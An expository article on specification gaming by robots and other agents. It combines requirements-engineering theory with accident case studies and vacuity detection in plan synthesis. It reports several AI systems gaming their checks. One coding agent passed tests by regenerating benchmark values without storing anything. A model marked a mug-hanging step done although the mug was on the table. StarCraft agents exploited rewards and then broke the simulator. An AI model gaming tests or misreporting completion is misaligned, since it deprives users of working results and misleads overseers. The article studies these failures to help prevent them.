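# Specification Gaming by Embodied Agents: How a Procedure Followed Perfectly Can Still Fail Its Purpose

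## What it means to follow a procedure and miss its purpose

An embodied agent, such as a robot arm, a drone or a driverless car, is a system that senses and acts in a physical world or a simulation of one. The people responsible for it normally require it to follow a procedure, which may be a list of steps, a route plan, a set of operating rules or a score to maximise, and they expect this to produce an outcome they want. Sometimes the agent follows the procedure exactly and the outcome still does not happen. Requirements engineers and machine-learning researchers have both studied such failures, largely in separate literatures and with different terms for the same things.

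Suppose a refinery sends a robot round its pipework every night to catch any vessel whose pressure has climbed past its safe limit. The robot must stop at 20 waypoints and photograph the gauge at each one. Software then reads the needle in each picture and sounds an alarm if the pressure is too high. One night the robot photographs all 20 gauges and logs "complete". But the vessel at the eleventh gauge is over its limit, and steam from a leaking valve has fogged the gauge. The software can't find the needle in the picture, so it sounds no alarm, and the pressure stays too high until morning.

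In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) introduce the two-gap framework, which gives terms for what went wrong. They developed it to judge programs written by AI agents, but it applies with little change to a robot's conduct.

| Symbol and name | Meaning | In the refinery |
|---|---|---|
| I, purpose | The outcome the people responsible want | Staff learn of any overpressure in time to act |
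| R, procedure | The written steps, rules, route or score | Visit 20 waypoints, photograph each gauge, run the reading software |
| M, assumed world | The conditions the procedure takes for granted | Clear air, so that a picture of a gauge shows its reading |
| W, real world | The conditions the agent actually meets | A leaking valve and fogged glass |
| E, check | Whatever decides that the agent satisfied the procedure | A log that counts stops and image files |

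Unlike the other entries, the purpose, I, as Krentsel and colleagues define it, has no authoritative written form, because any attempt to write it down becomes part of R. Nobody can therefore compare the two directly. Somebody with the authority to judge outcomes has to look at what the agent did and say whether it was acceptable.

People also tend to leave the purpose out when they write procedures. *Distill* (2026), which describes a tool for instructing robots, cites earlier findings that users think about tasks as sequences of actions rather than as outcomes. In its hospital example, a user tells the robot to deliver ibuprofen to a doctor. The outcome is that the doctor has the ibuprofen, which a nurse could achieve just as well. For a request like "store the sample safely", *Physical AI* (2026) requires an acceptable outcome, the permissible ways of handling the sample, and evidence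 of completion, which correspond fairly closely to I, R and E.

### The argument inside a procedure

Every procedure carries an argument, usually unstated: if the assumed world holds and the agent carries out the procedure, then the purpose follows. In symbols,

$$M \land R \Rightarrow I.$$

The idea is much older than AI agents. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed the underlying framework in the 1990s in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, which explains how requirements, specifications and knowledge of the environment fit together. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) defines a requirement as a condition on the environment, which is closer to what the table calls the purpose. A specification, which is closer to the procedure, is a restricted version of the requirement that tells the builder enough to make the machine.

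*What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) illustrates the argument with a building whose owner wants only authorised people to get in. A lock cannot detect whether someone is authorised, so the specification requires the door to open when someone enters a valid password. Meeting the specification achieves the owner's goal only if authorised staff remember their passwords and keep them secret. This is probably true in an office. In a care home where residents forget their passwords and share them, the same program still satisfies the specification, but the building is no longer secure.

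M is false in the care home case. Krentsel and colleagues call the difference between M and W the model gap, and the fogged gauge is another instance of it. The steam is the triggering condition, the circumstance that exposes the gap. On dry nights the same procedure would have worked for years. Designers seldom make such assumptions deliberately. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes them as details that "simply never occurred to the designer".

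The argument can also fail even when every assumption is true. Suppose the air is clear, the picture is sharp and the software correctly flags the overpressure, but the procedure sends flags to a weekly report. Everyone at the plant knows that an overpressured vessel needs attention within the hour. M holds and the agent carries out R, but I still does not follow. This difference between the procedure and its purpose is a requirement gap. Here it comes from an omission, but Krentsel and colleagues also list ambiguity, conflicting requirements, and change, where a rule that once matched what people wanted no longer does.

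Repairing one gap does not repair the other. A heated lens cover would deal with the steam but leave the weekly report unchanged. One episode can involve both gaps, though, and deciding which one it belongs to is then partly a matter of judgement. The fogged gauge exposed a false assumption about clear air, but one could as easily say that the procedure lacked a step for unreadable gauges. The main example of Krentsel and colleagues also involves both gaps. An AI agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves values and returns them on request. It reached about six times the throughput and passed every correctness test by regenerating the benchmark's predictable test values when they were requested, without storing anything. The requirements did not include storing whatever values a client supplies, and the test environment was built on the assumption that a program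 could predict the values.

Krentsel and colleagues think that no author, however careful, can close both gaps in advance, at least for systems in an open and changing world. People can often judge a concrete result more easily than they can state the rule behind their judgement, so part of the purpose stays unstated until something violates it. Few people would think to write down that a store must store things, for example. The model gap concerns what M leaves out, which reasoning inside M cannot reveal. They allow exceptions for bounded problems. If an 8-bit adder only has to give the right sum for every pair of inputs, both gaps can be closed for that property, though not for its timing or its behaviour when hot. A refinery is not a bounded problem, so their framework depends on people revising R, M and E based on what they see in deployment.

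### When the check is wrong

A different fault can arise in the procedure's own record-keeping. Suppose the robot's camera jams at waypoint 14 and saves the previous picture again. The log shows 20 stops and 20 files, and the run is marked "complete". The agent violated R, but E passed it. Krentsel and colleagues call this an evaluation gap and distinguish it from the other two because people can in principle close it. R is written down, M already covers the conditions, and a better check would compare the pictures. On the night of the steam, however, even a perfect check would have passed the robot.

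A robot that judges its own work can follow a procedure and still miss its purpose. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tests OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller, in simulation and on physical machines. In one simulated task, the model had to hang mugs on pegs. It marked the step complete because a mug's handle overlapped a peg in the view from the robot's head camera, but the mug was never hung and ended up on the table.

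A check can also fail a run that achieved its purpose. *SPECOLA* (2026), which presents a tool for evaluating robots against specifications, examines a benchmark task in which a robot must put two mugs on two plates. The benchmark's designers had set its pass threshold by hand. It failed five of 50 runs by one policy (the rule, usually a trained network, by which an agent chooses its actions), although both mugs were resting on their plates in all five. Counting those runs as successes raises the policy's success rate from 90% to 100%. So neither a "pass" nor a "fail" from E proves whether the agent achieved the purpose.

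### Gaming the rule and merely obeying it

Krakovna and colleagues, writing for DeepMind, define specification gaming as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In their opening example, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

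Taken word for word, the definition also fits the refinery robot, which satisfied the literal specification without producing the intended outcome. Yet most readers would hesitate to say that the robot gamed anything, and Krakovna and colleagues write about an agent "exploiting a loophole". The Lego arm tried many behaviours in training and learned the flip because it scored well, but no such search led the refinery robot to the steam.

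Some authors use "specification gaming" only for the first kind of case. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) defines it as an agent exploiting a literal reward specification. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) ties it to agents trained on imperfect rewards. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, describes AI that can "game a training signal". This narrow use is reasonable, because a single term for both kinds of case hides a difference in cause. The broad definition is also useful, because an observer can often establish that an agent followed its instructions literally and missed their purpose without knowing how the behaviour arose. Using the broad sense does little harm as long as each case is reported with its cause.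 Reward hacking is then the narrower term, for specification gaming that optimisation produced.

Agents can find loopholes at deployment as well as in training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) separates reward hacking, which a model learns during training, from gaming at deployment, where a model exploits a flaw in the task in front of it. A robot that plans its own actions could do the second without any training on that task. Selection matters in both cases. For Krentsel and colleagues, reward hacking requires that optimisation chose a behaviour *because* its score benefited from a gap, but it does not require deception or intent. In their example, a timing bug that simply slips past the tests is not reward hacking. The same bug is reward hacking if an agent removed the safeguards against such bugs to gain speed and the tests omitted the workload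 that would expose the damage.

The clearest account of an agent that only executes an incomplete rule concerns software agents rather than robots. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this literal execution, meaning that the agent's estimate of what the task requires never moves beyond what the user stated. In the paper's running example, an online checkout keeps timing out and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. According to the request logs, a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that builds exactly what the user asked for charges customers twice and gains nothing from it.

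Incomplete instructions appear to be normal. Liu and colleagues examined 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents and found that 56% of the initial instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added afterwards, 52% could have been inferred from the project itself. On a benchmark they built around such omissions, the success rates of eight leading models fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when the models received partial instead of full instructions. That drop is a poor guide to everyday work, because the partial instructions never cover more than two of the five requirements in a task. The session data are a better guide to how often users leave out requirements, but they cover only coding agents, and people who instruct robots may not leave out as much.

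The cause of a failure affects how long a fix lasts. If a procedure fails because nobody thought of steam, adding a rule about steam will probably work until another unforeseen condition arises. But if the failure came from a search that found a loophole, further search can find another one after the fix. Dharna and colleagues describe agents in the game StarCraft II that were rewarded for damaging enemy units and learned to let the enemies' shields regenerate so they could damage the shields again. After the researchers patched this exploit, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

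### Three questions for sorting a case

Three questions help in assessing a report of an agent that did as instructed and still failed. Did the agent carry out every step? Did it miss the intended outcome? Would doing the same steps better have helped?

If the answer to the first question is "no", the episode is non-compliance, because the agent skipped a step, did it wrongly, or had a fault that prevented it. The mug on the table is an example, and so is the jammed camera, whatever the log recorded. Answering the question requires evidence about what the agent did, which E alone cannot provide.

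The second question helps avoid a different mistake, which is treating an ugly or surprising method as a failure. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped block at one end and Move 37 at the other. Move 37 was a move by the Go program AlphaGo that startled human experts and proved pivotal in the game. They concede that nobody has an objective way to tell the two apart, so someone has to say what the purpose was.

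The third question matters most. Even with a steadier arm and a sharper lens, the refinery robot would have photographed fog. When more skill at the same steps changes nothing, the fault lies in the procedure or its assumptions, and the episode is a failure despite compliance. If the robot had instead taken its picture while still rolling, and motion had caused the blur, a more careful run would have caught the overpressure and the shortfall would be one of performance. With reward hacking, improving the score can make the outcome worse. The survey of reward hacking reports a formal definition along these lines, in which optimising an imperfect proxy strictly lowers expected performance on the true objective.

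These answers depend on exactly what R includes. If the wording of the refinery's procedure is "photograph each gauge", the robot complied. If the procedure requires the robot to "obtain a legible photograph of each gauge", it failed to comply, and the check was at fault for passing it. Because the word "legible" changes how the case is classified, anyone classifying a real case needs the wording in force at the time, not a version revised afterwards.

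### What a body adds

Most of this applies as much to a payments program as to a robot. Embodiment makes gaps between a procedure and its purpose harder to see, and finding them takes more resources.

A robot's view of its task is always partial. Easterbrook writes that a machine usually lacks access to the phenomena that define its purpose. The refinery robot has camera images but cannot directly observe the pressure inside the vessel. In the GPT-6 Astra tests, the model tried to put a flower into a vase with one arm, but the gripper's camera did not show the mouth of the vase, and the flower dropped beside it. On a two-armed robot, the model moved the free arm until its camera showed the opening, and the flower went in. Whether a step works can depend on where a camera points, which few written procedures mention.

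Physical actions may also be impossible to undo. A robot can't reverse a spill the way a programmer can restore an earlier version of a file. In one simulated assembly task, a peg slipped from the robot's grip and fell to the floor out of reach, ending the attempt with most of its allotted steps unused. Physical processes also continue while an agent decides what to do. In a simulated kitchen that kept running while the model deliberated, GPT-6 Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but the burner went off about 90 seconds after the egg set, and by then the egg had charred.

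Other people in the scene, most of whom never saw the procedure, also have claims on the robot's behaviour that the person who gave the order may not think to mention. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* sketches how a judge might score the request "make breakfast". Much of the sketch covers requirements the request doesn't state, including that the robot must never touch a person and must close the refrigerator within a minute of opening it. Checking only the final state of the room would miss many violations of these requirements. In one trial, the model opened the refrigerator to put milk away, then started carrying fruit and left the door open for more than seven minutes, but the door was shut by the end of the episode. There were few trials in that household, and the paper presents them as illustrations rather than estimates of rates.

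Tests that only check whether a robot follows its rules can miss the same failure. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *EmbodiSafety* that safety evaluations centred on rule following and yes-or-no judgements do not adequately assess whether a model understands the hazards around it. They built a benchmark of 1,632 tasks to examine that understanding directly. The refinery robot would do well on a rule-following test because it photographed every gauge on its list.

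## Procedures that rest on a false assumption about the world

Zave and Jackson's *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997) gives the argument inside a procedure a form that engineers can check. It separates a machine from its environment. University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary taken from the paper, defines the environment as the portion of the real world relevant to a software project. The machine is the computer-based device that the project builds and connects to that environment. Domain knowledge, K, describes how the environment behaves whatever the machine does. R and S stand for the requirement and the specification, and S may mention only events that the machine can sense or control. The engineers have finished only when

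$$K, S \vdash R,$$

which means that one can prove the requirement from the domain knowledge and the specification together. In the letters of the refinery table, K is the assumed world M, S is the procedure R, and their R is the purpose I, so the condition becomes $M, R \vdash I$.

Zave and Jackson require more than the proof. Somebody must also check, informally, that each statement of domain knowledge is true of the environment, and the engineers must show that the specification and the domain knowledge are consistent. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a specification that contradicted the domain knowledge would "satisfy" every requirement, including absurd ones.

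Landing machines show how the informal check goes wrong. Many of them must do something as soon as they are on the ground, such as cutting an engine or raising a brake, and must never do it in the air. Call the fact of being on the ground L. The machine has no direct access to L. It has a sign, s, such as a compressed shock absorber or a height reading of zero, and engineers write the rule about the sign:

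- purpose: the machine acts if and only if L
- rule: the machine acts if and only if s
- assumption: s if and only if L

The proof takes one line because the assumption lets us replace s with L in the rule. But the assumption can be false. If the sign is missing when the machine is on the ground, the machine fails to take an action it needs. If the sign appears while the machine is in the air, the machine acts too early. Designers can make early action rarer by requiring several signs to agree, but the machine is then more likely to miss a real landing.

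### Lufthansa flight 2904

On 14 September 1993, an Airbus A320 arriving from Frankfurt ran off the end of a runway at Warsaw in heavy rain and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. The official Polish report (transcription hosted by the University of Bielefeld, 1996) describes three braking systems, each with its own test for whether the aircraft had landed.

| System | What it does | Condition for it to work |
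|---|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Panels on the wings that destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway | The shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs are compressed, which takes at least 6,300 kg on each, or the wheels on both legs are turning faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | Turn engine thrust forwards | The shock absorbers on both main legs are compressed |
| Wheel brakes | Slow the wheels | In the normal mode, the wheels on both legs have reached 80% of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates |

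Spoilers or reverse thrust in flight could bring an aircraft down, so the designers sensibly made these conditions hard to meet by accident. The pilots could not override them, even in an emergency. The designers assumed that an aircraft would have enough weight on both main legs soon after landing. This requirement seems modest, since two loads of 6,300 kg come to about a fifth of the 58.9 tonnes that the A320 weighed that afternoon.

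The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sharp change of wind over a short distance, and flew the approach about 20 knots faster than normal, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They also banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind, but they actually had a tailwind, which was still 18 knots at touchdown. The right landing gear touched down 770 m past the start of the runway, hard enough to compress its shock absorber. At that speed the wings were still producing a lot of lift, and the left shock absorber did not compress until nine seconds later and 755 m further on, when the airspeed had fallen to 136 knots. Meanwhile, the pilots tried the wheel brakes and pulled the reverser levers to full, but neither system responded. When the left landing gear's switch closed, the spoilers came out fully within two seconds and the reversers reached full power in five. By then only about 900 m of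 runway remained, and the aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots.

Accounts differ on how much the water contributed to the delay. The Polish commission attributed the nine seconds to lift left over from the excess speed, citing an analysis by the manufacturer Aerospatiale. It described aquaplaning, in which tyres ride on a film of water and lose their grip, as a problem of the later roll along the runway. Another analysis on the University of Bielefeld site attributes part of the delay to aquaplaning, because the sliding tyres never spun up to the speed the system required. The faulty sign was therefore weight in the first explanation and wheel rotation in the second. If the left wheels were off the runway, as in the commission's timeline, the wheel-speed route to the spoilers would not have helped. The commission is also inconsistent about the wheel brakes. It ties them to the 72-knot threshold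 in its narrative, but expressly denies this in its description of the system and gives the 80% rule. The other analysis also gives the 80% rule, so that version is probably right.

A rough calculation suggests that the aircraft could have stopped in time without the lock-out, but only just. It was moving at about 87 m/s when the right leg touched down. At the average deceleration it later achieved, it would have needed 1,800 to 2,000 m to stop, depending on how the average is calculated, and it had 2,030 m. This assumes full braking from the moment of touchdown, which no aircraft achieves.

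The commission put the crew's decisions first in its statement of cause. It listed design features that limited the braking systems, and the manual's thin information about longer landing distances, as also affecting the crew's actions. The crew had followed only one of the manual's recommendations for windshear, which was to add speed. They had switched off the weather radar and had not acted on a cockpit display of the tailwind, which exceeded the aircraft's limit. They also continued the landing when they could have climbed away. The crew's part in the accident was largely non-compliance, but the braking logic failed despite doing exactly what its designers had specified.

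The one recommendation the crew followed made matters worse. Extra speed protects an aircraft from a sudden loss of wind over its wings, but it also keeps weight off the wheels after touchdown. The windshear procedure therefore undermined an assumption behind the braking procedure, though each could look sound to someone who reviewed it alone. Lufthansa's manual warned that excess speed could lengthen the landing roll by about 25%, but it gave pilots no way to calculate the distance they would need. Airbus's manual allowed 15 extra knots where Lufthansa's allowed 20, and Airbus later warned against keeping the excess until touchdown.

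### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which disappeared on arrival at Mars in December 1999, probably received its sign of landing too early, rather than too late as at Warsaw. The lander was to descend on a parachute, unfold its three legs, drop away from the parachute and slow itself with engines until it touched the ground. According to SpaceNews' *TESTIMONY BEFORE THE HOUSE SCIENCE COMMITTEE*, a magnetic sensor in each leg detected contact, and the software accepted a contact signal as a valid touchdown if it lasted for two consecutive readings. A valid touchdown triggered engine shutdown.

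Requiring two readings presumably protected against a stray electrical blip that lasted for only one. It assumed that any longer signal came from contact with the ground. But the jolt of the legs unfolding also produced a signal, which could last for both readings. The engines would have kept running at first, because the legs unfolded high above the surface, before the software began using the sensor data. According to Dr. Dobb's, the software enabled that data at a height of 40 m. If it still held the earlier signal, it would have shut the engines down immediately, and the lander would have fallen and hit the ground at 22 m/s.

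Engineers had to reconstruct all this from tests on other hardware. Spaceflight Now reports that the problem came to light in January 2000, during tests of a similar lander that NASA was preparing for 2001. The sensors tripped in four of five leg deployments. The official inquiry, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), had no data from the descent because the last signal came before the lander entered the atmosphere. According to the testimony in SpaceNews, the review board found "compelling evidence" for premature shutdown but could not rule out other failures without flight data. Harwood wrote for CBS News that nobody can know for certain unless somebody finds the wreckage. The evidence for the flaw is much better than the evidence that it destroyed the lander. One official said that "had everything else worked perfectly, this one would have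 gotten us," but a heat shield failure, for instance, could have destroyed the craft before the software reached the point where the flaw mattered.

Some people on the project already knew about the signal. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001), an entry in the agency's collection of lessons learned, calls the transients "known" and finds that neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for anyone to verify immunity to them. Dr. Dobb's reports instead that the project did require the software to ignore such events but did not describe them, so the software designers failed to allow for them properly. The two accounts are compatible if the project had a general instruction that never reached the programmers as a description of this particular signal. On either account, the true statement "unfolding the legs produces a contact signal" was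 available to the project but missing from the K of the proof. The steam in the refinery came as a surprise, whereas here someone could have repaired the argument before launch just by asking the right colleague.

A test should have caught the omission anyway. Lockheed Martin, which built the lander, ran a full-scale test of the landing gear before launch. Thomas Young, who led a NASA review of the loss, told reporters that the test found nothing because a design error had left the touchdown sensors wrongly wired, so they produced no signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. Krentsel and colleagues separate assumptions about the conditions in which a system runs from assumptions about how the check observes it. Both kinds were false here. The flight software depended on a contact signal meaning contact, and the test depended on working sensors.

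### Amazon's MK30 delivery drones

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed within four minutes of each other while coming in to land at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, gives their heights as 217 and 183 feet when the software cut power to all six propellers. The rule, like the Mars lander's, was to stop the motors once the aircraft had landed. It rested on the assumption that the aircraft was on the ground whenever its lidar, a sensor that measures distance by bouncing laser pulses off the ground, gave a reading of ground level.

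The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) told the New York Post that the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down", and blamed an incorrect altitude reading from newly installed software (quoted in DroneDJ, 2025). RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB's record for one of the two crashes, gives the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update, which led to a loss of engine power in flight.

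Why the new software misread the height is less clear. In the best-known account, Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that the update had made rain more likely to confuse the lidar. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. The copied record classes the weather as good enough to fly by sight, but light rain can fall in such weather. The probable cause mentions neither rain nor lidar. It seems safest to treat the software update as the established cause and rain as a disputed trigger.

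If there was no rain, the assumption that a ground-level reading meant the drone was on the ground became false only because Amazon changed the software that produced the reading. Krentsel and colleagues observe that models of the environment become outdated as software, hardware and operating procedures change. An update can therefore invalidate an assumption that engineers tested properly and found true, even if nobody changes the rule that depends on it. The two drones crashed while Amazon was testing the new software at a closed site, where it says it pushes aircraft to their limits, so in this case testing did expose the problem.

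A second sign of landing might have prevented the crashes. The MK30's predecessor, the MK27, had two metal prongs called squat switches, which were pushed in when the aircraft touched down. According to one of Bloomberg's anonymous sources, the MK27's navigation system confirmed a landing only if two of its three sensors detected one, so a false lidar reading could not have stopped the motors while both prongs were extended. Amazon left the switches off the MK30, possibly because the MK27 was meant to land in customers' gardens, while the MK30 drops its parcels from about 13 feet. Amazon called the reporting misleading. A spokesperson said that it was irresponsible to assume that swapping one system for another would have prevented a past accident, that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, and that the newer drone was safer than the old one. She declined to explain how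 the MK30's altitude sensing works, so outsiders can't judge whether the replacement was as independent of the lidar as a metal prong. After the crashes, Amazon revised the altitude-sensing system, and the Federal Aviation Administration approved the changes in March 2025.

Squat switches are similar to the shock-absorber switches on the A320, and waiting for those delayed braking on flight 2904 by nine seconds. Little harm is done if a landed drone's propellers spin for another second, but an airliner on a wet runway may need every second of braking it can get. The number of signs a rule should wait for depends on how much harm each kind of error does, so it may change with the machine or its job.

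### When a plan makes its own assumption false

In the landing cases, the machine did not seek out the circumstances that defeated its rule. But a machine whose plan comes from an automatic search can make an assumption false by its own actions, and this may count as success under the wording of its instructions.

Engineers sometimes write a robot's mission as a formula and let a program work out the plan. The usual language is linear temporal logic, which treats the robot's activity as an endless series of snapshots. In each snapshot a simple statement, such as "the door is open", is either true or false. Temporal operators turn these into statements about the whole series:

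- $\Box p$ ("always p") means that p is true in every snapshot from now on.
- $\Diamond p$ ("eventually p") means that p is true now or in some later snapshot.
- $\Box\Diamond p$ ("always eventually p") means that, whatever snapshot we have reached, p will be true again at some point, so p keeps happening for ever.

The series is infinite because missions like patrolling have no end. An engineer can use these operators to write "never enter the stairwell" as $\Box \neg \text{stairwell}$, where $\neg$ means "not", and "keep returning to the charger" as $\Box\Diamond\,\text{charger}$.

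To find a plan, the program treats the mission as a game between the robot and its environment. At each step the environment can change, as when a door opens or closes, and the robot responds. The program searches for a strategy that makes the formula true whatever the environment does. Computer scientists call this reactive synthesis. It is appealing because the resulting plan comes with a proof, though the proof covers only the formula and the model of the game.

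Suppose a security robot must keep inspecting a storeroom. The room has one door, which opens outwards into the corridor, and only people can open it. When the door is open, the robot can go in, look round and come out again. No strategy can guarantee $\Box\Diamond\,\text{inspect}$, because people might keep the door shut for ever. The engineer therefore makes the demand conditional on an assumption, A, that the door keeps opening. If A holds, the robot must deliver the guarantee, G, that it keeps inspecting:

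$$\underbrace{\Box\Diamond\,\text{open}}_{A} \;\rightarrow\; \underbrace{\Box\Diamond\,\text{inspect}}_{G}$$

A statement of the form "if A then G" is false only when A is true and G is false, so it is true whenever A is false. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. A person who promises "if it rains tomorrow, I'll bring an umbrella" does not break the promise by leaving the umbrella at home on a dry day.

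But the robot can influence the antecedent. If it parks against the storeroom door, nobody can open it.

| What happens | A: the door keeps opening | G: the robot keeps inspecting | If A then G |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot waits beside the door and goes in when people open it, as they do every day | True | True | True |
| The robot stays on its charger while people use the door every day | True | False | False |
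| The robot waits beside the door, but the owners have locked the room for good | False | False | True |
| The robot parks against the door and stays there | False | False | True |

The formula treats the locked room and the blocked door alike because it depends only on what happened, not on who caused it. Most people would excuse the robot that found the room locked but be annoyed with the one that blocked the door. An ordinary synthesis program accepts any winning strategy, and parking against the door wins against every possible environment. If the engineer also asks for the plan that uses the least energy, parking will probably beat waiting, since a parked robot never has to drive into the room.

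Nobody trained this robot, but a search found the plan and accepted it because it satisfied the formula. That makes it a case of gaming, like the flipped Lego block and unlike the A320's braking logic. It also differs from the A320 in that the gap is in the requirement, which doesn't include keeping the door usable. The program's model of the world was accurate, and the search could find the plan only because the model included the fact that a parked robot holds the door shut. Checking the finished plan for the consistency that Zave and Jackson demand would have caught the omission. The domain knowledge includes "the door keeps opening" and the plan ensures that it never opens, so no possible run satisfies both.

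Two obvious repairs don't work well. The engineer could drop the condition and require both that the door keeps opening and that the robot keeps inspecting. But the robot can't open the door, so the program would correctly report that no plan exists. The engineer could instead add a rule against parking at the door. That closes this loophole, but if the model also lets the robot switch off the door's electric opener, the next search may return a plan that does so, much as the StarCraft agents moved on to a new exploit after the researchers patched the old one.

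### Detecting empty success, and planning without it

Engineers met the same difficulty earlier in hardware verification, where a program called a model checker tests whether a design satisfies a formula in every possible run. The checker supplies a failing run if the design violates the formula, but it traditionally supplied nothing if the design passed, and engineers moved on. Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh, working at IBM, reported in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997) that typically about a fifth of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design. In their experience, these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the formula or the model of the environment. The figure is not direct evidence about robots, but it suggests that writing conditional requirements routinely leads to vacuous passes.

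Kupferman and Vardi generalised the method in *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking* (1999). They ask, for each part of a formula that has passed, whether that part made any difference. The checker replaces the part with whichever constant, "true" or "false", makes the formula harder to satisfy, and runs again. If the design still passes, the part was irrelevant and the pass was vacuous. For the storeroom, one replaces the guarantee with "false":

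$$\Box\Diamond\,\text{open} \rightarrow \text{false}$$

This is true only in runs where the door does not keep opening. The blocking plan still passes, so its original pass had nothing to do with inspecting the room. The waiting plan now fails because people do keep opening the door in some of its runs, so its original pass was genuine. The method can also produce what Kupferman and Vardi call an interesting witness, a run that satisfies the formula non-vacuously. For the waiting plan, the engineer would see a run in which the door keeps opening and the robot keeps going in.

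Vacuity detection takes about one more verification run for each part of the formula, so it is feasible whenever the first run was. It can show that something is wrong, but the engineer has to work out the repair. It also applies to the plan as a whole, so it can miss a partial evasion. For example, a robot might inspect properly until somebody leaves a box in the corridor, and from then on park against the door. In the runs where no box ever appears, the door can keep opening and the robot inspects as it should. Those runs are enough to make the pass non-vacuous, so the check does not flag the runs in which the robot parks against the door.

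The Mars lander's leg test was the same kind of empty success, though it involved no temporal logic. The software could not mistake a leg-deployment signal for a landing in that test because the badly wired sensors sent no signal. An engineer who had looked for an interesting witness, meaning a test run in which the signal appeared and the software ignored it, would have found none.

Checking a finished plan still leaves someone to find a better one. *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* (Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem, 2015) builds the restriction into the search for a robot's plan. A cooperative plan does not work towards breaking the assumptions it relies on, so the environment can still satisfy them. *Environmentally-Friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) develops a closely related idea. It reports that synthesis tools often produce strategies that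 satisfy a specification by actively preventing an assumption from holding, and it adds a condition called non-conflictingness. Under this condition, the environment must still be able to fulfil its assumptions about what keeps happening at every point the robot's strategy can reach.

Their method applies to a class of formulas called GR(1) ("generalised reactivity of rank one"). In the simplest case, these state that if several things keep happening in the environment, then several things the robot is responsible for will keep happening. The storeroom formula is the smallest example. Engineers like the class because programs can solve games with these formulas much faster than games for temporal logic in general. To find the situations from which the robot can win, the standard algorithm refines a guess until it stops changing, using three nested loops of this kind. Majumdar and colleagues'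 algorithm uses four, and they show that its worst-case running time grows at the same rate, although the extra loop may make it slower on a particular problem.

In return, the robot's plan has a stronger guarantee. If an environment would satisfy the plan's assumptions on its own, both the assumptions and the guarantees still hold when the robot is there. The waiting plan meets this condition, but the blocking plan does not, because once the robot is parked for good the door can never open again. The partial evasion fails too, since non-conflictingness applies at every point the strategy can reach, including after somebody has left a box in the corridor.

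The stricter condition also leaves some missions without a plan. Suppose the engineer adds that the robot must watch a fire panel forever, and the only spot with a view of the panel is against the storeroom door. An ordinary program returns a plan in which the robot parks there and watches the panel, which makes the assumption about the door fail. A program that requires non-conflictingness reports that there is no solution. This is less convenient but more useful, because the engineer learns before switching the robot on that the two duties clash, and can move the panel or give up one of the duties.

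Non-conflictingness still permits behaviour that would disrupt people in the building. The assumption "the door keeps opening" sets no deadline, so a robot could block the door for a week, move away long enough for one person to get through, and block it for another week. The door could still open infinitely often, and the robot could inspect each time it did. To rule this out, someone has to anticipate the problem and add a requirement with a time limit. The condition also protects only the assumptions that the engineer wrote down. If nobody mentioned that people need the corridor as a fire escape, a plan that obstructs it may still satisfy the condition.

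None of these methods tests whether an assumption was true. If the owners lock the storeroom for good, the robot waiting beside the door has a cooperative, non-conflicting plan that it carries out perfectly, and it never inspects the room again. A driverless car with a sound plan for a road that has since flooded or closed is in a similar position. The engineer could monitor the assumption while the robot works by adding a rule that the robot must tell someone when the door has stayed shut for a day. The robot still couldn't get into the room, but the people who wanted it inspected would know that the inspections had stopped.

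## Robots trained to satisfy a measure of success

The synthesis program that parked a robot against a door did its searching before the robot moved. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error instead. A robot starts with a policy, often a poor or random one, and attempts the task. At each step, or only at the end, it receives a number called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions followed by more reward than usual become more likely, and it repeats this over thousands of attempts. In symbols, it looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward,

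$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the attempts that $\pi$ produces. The algorithm has no access to the task except through $r_t$. If an easier behaviour earns the same numbers, nothing in the formula favours the task.

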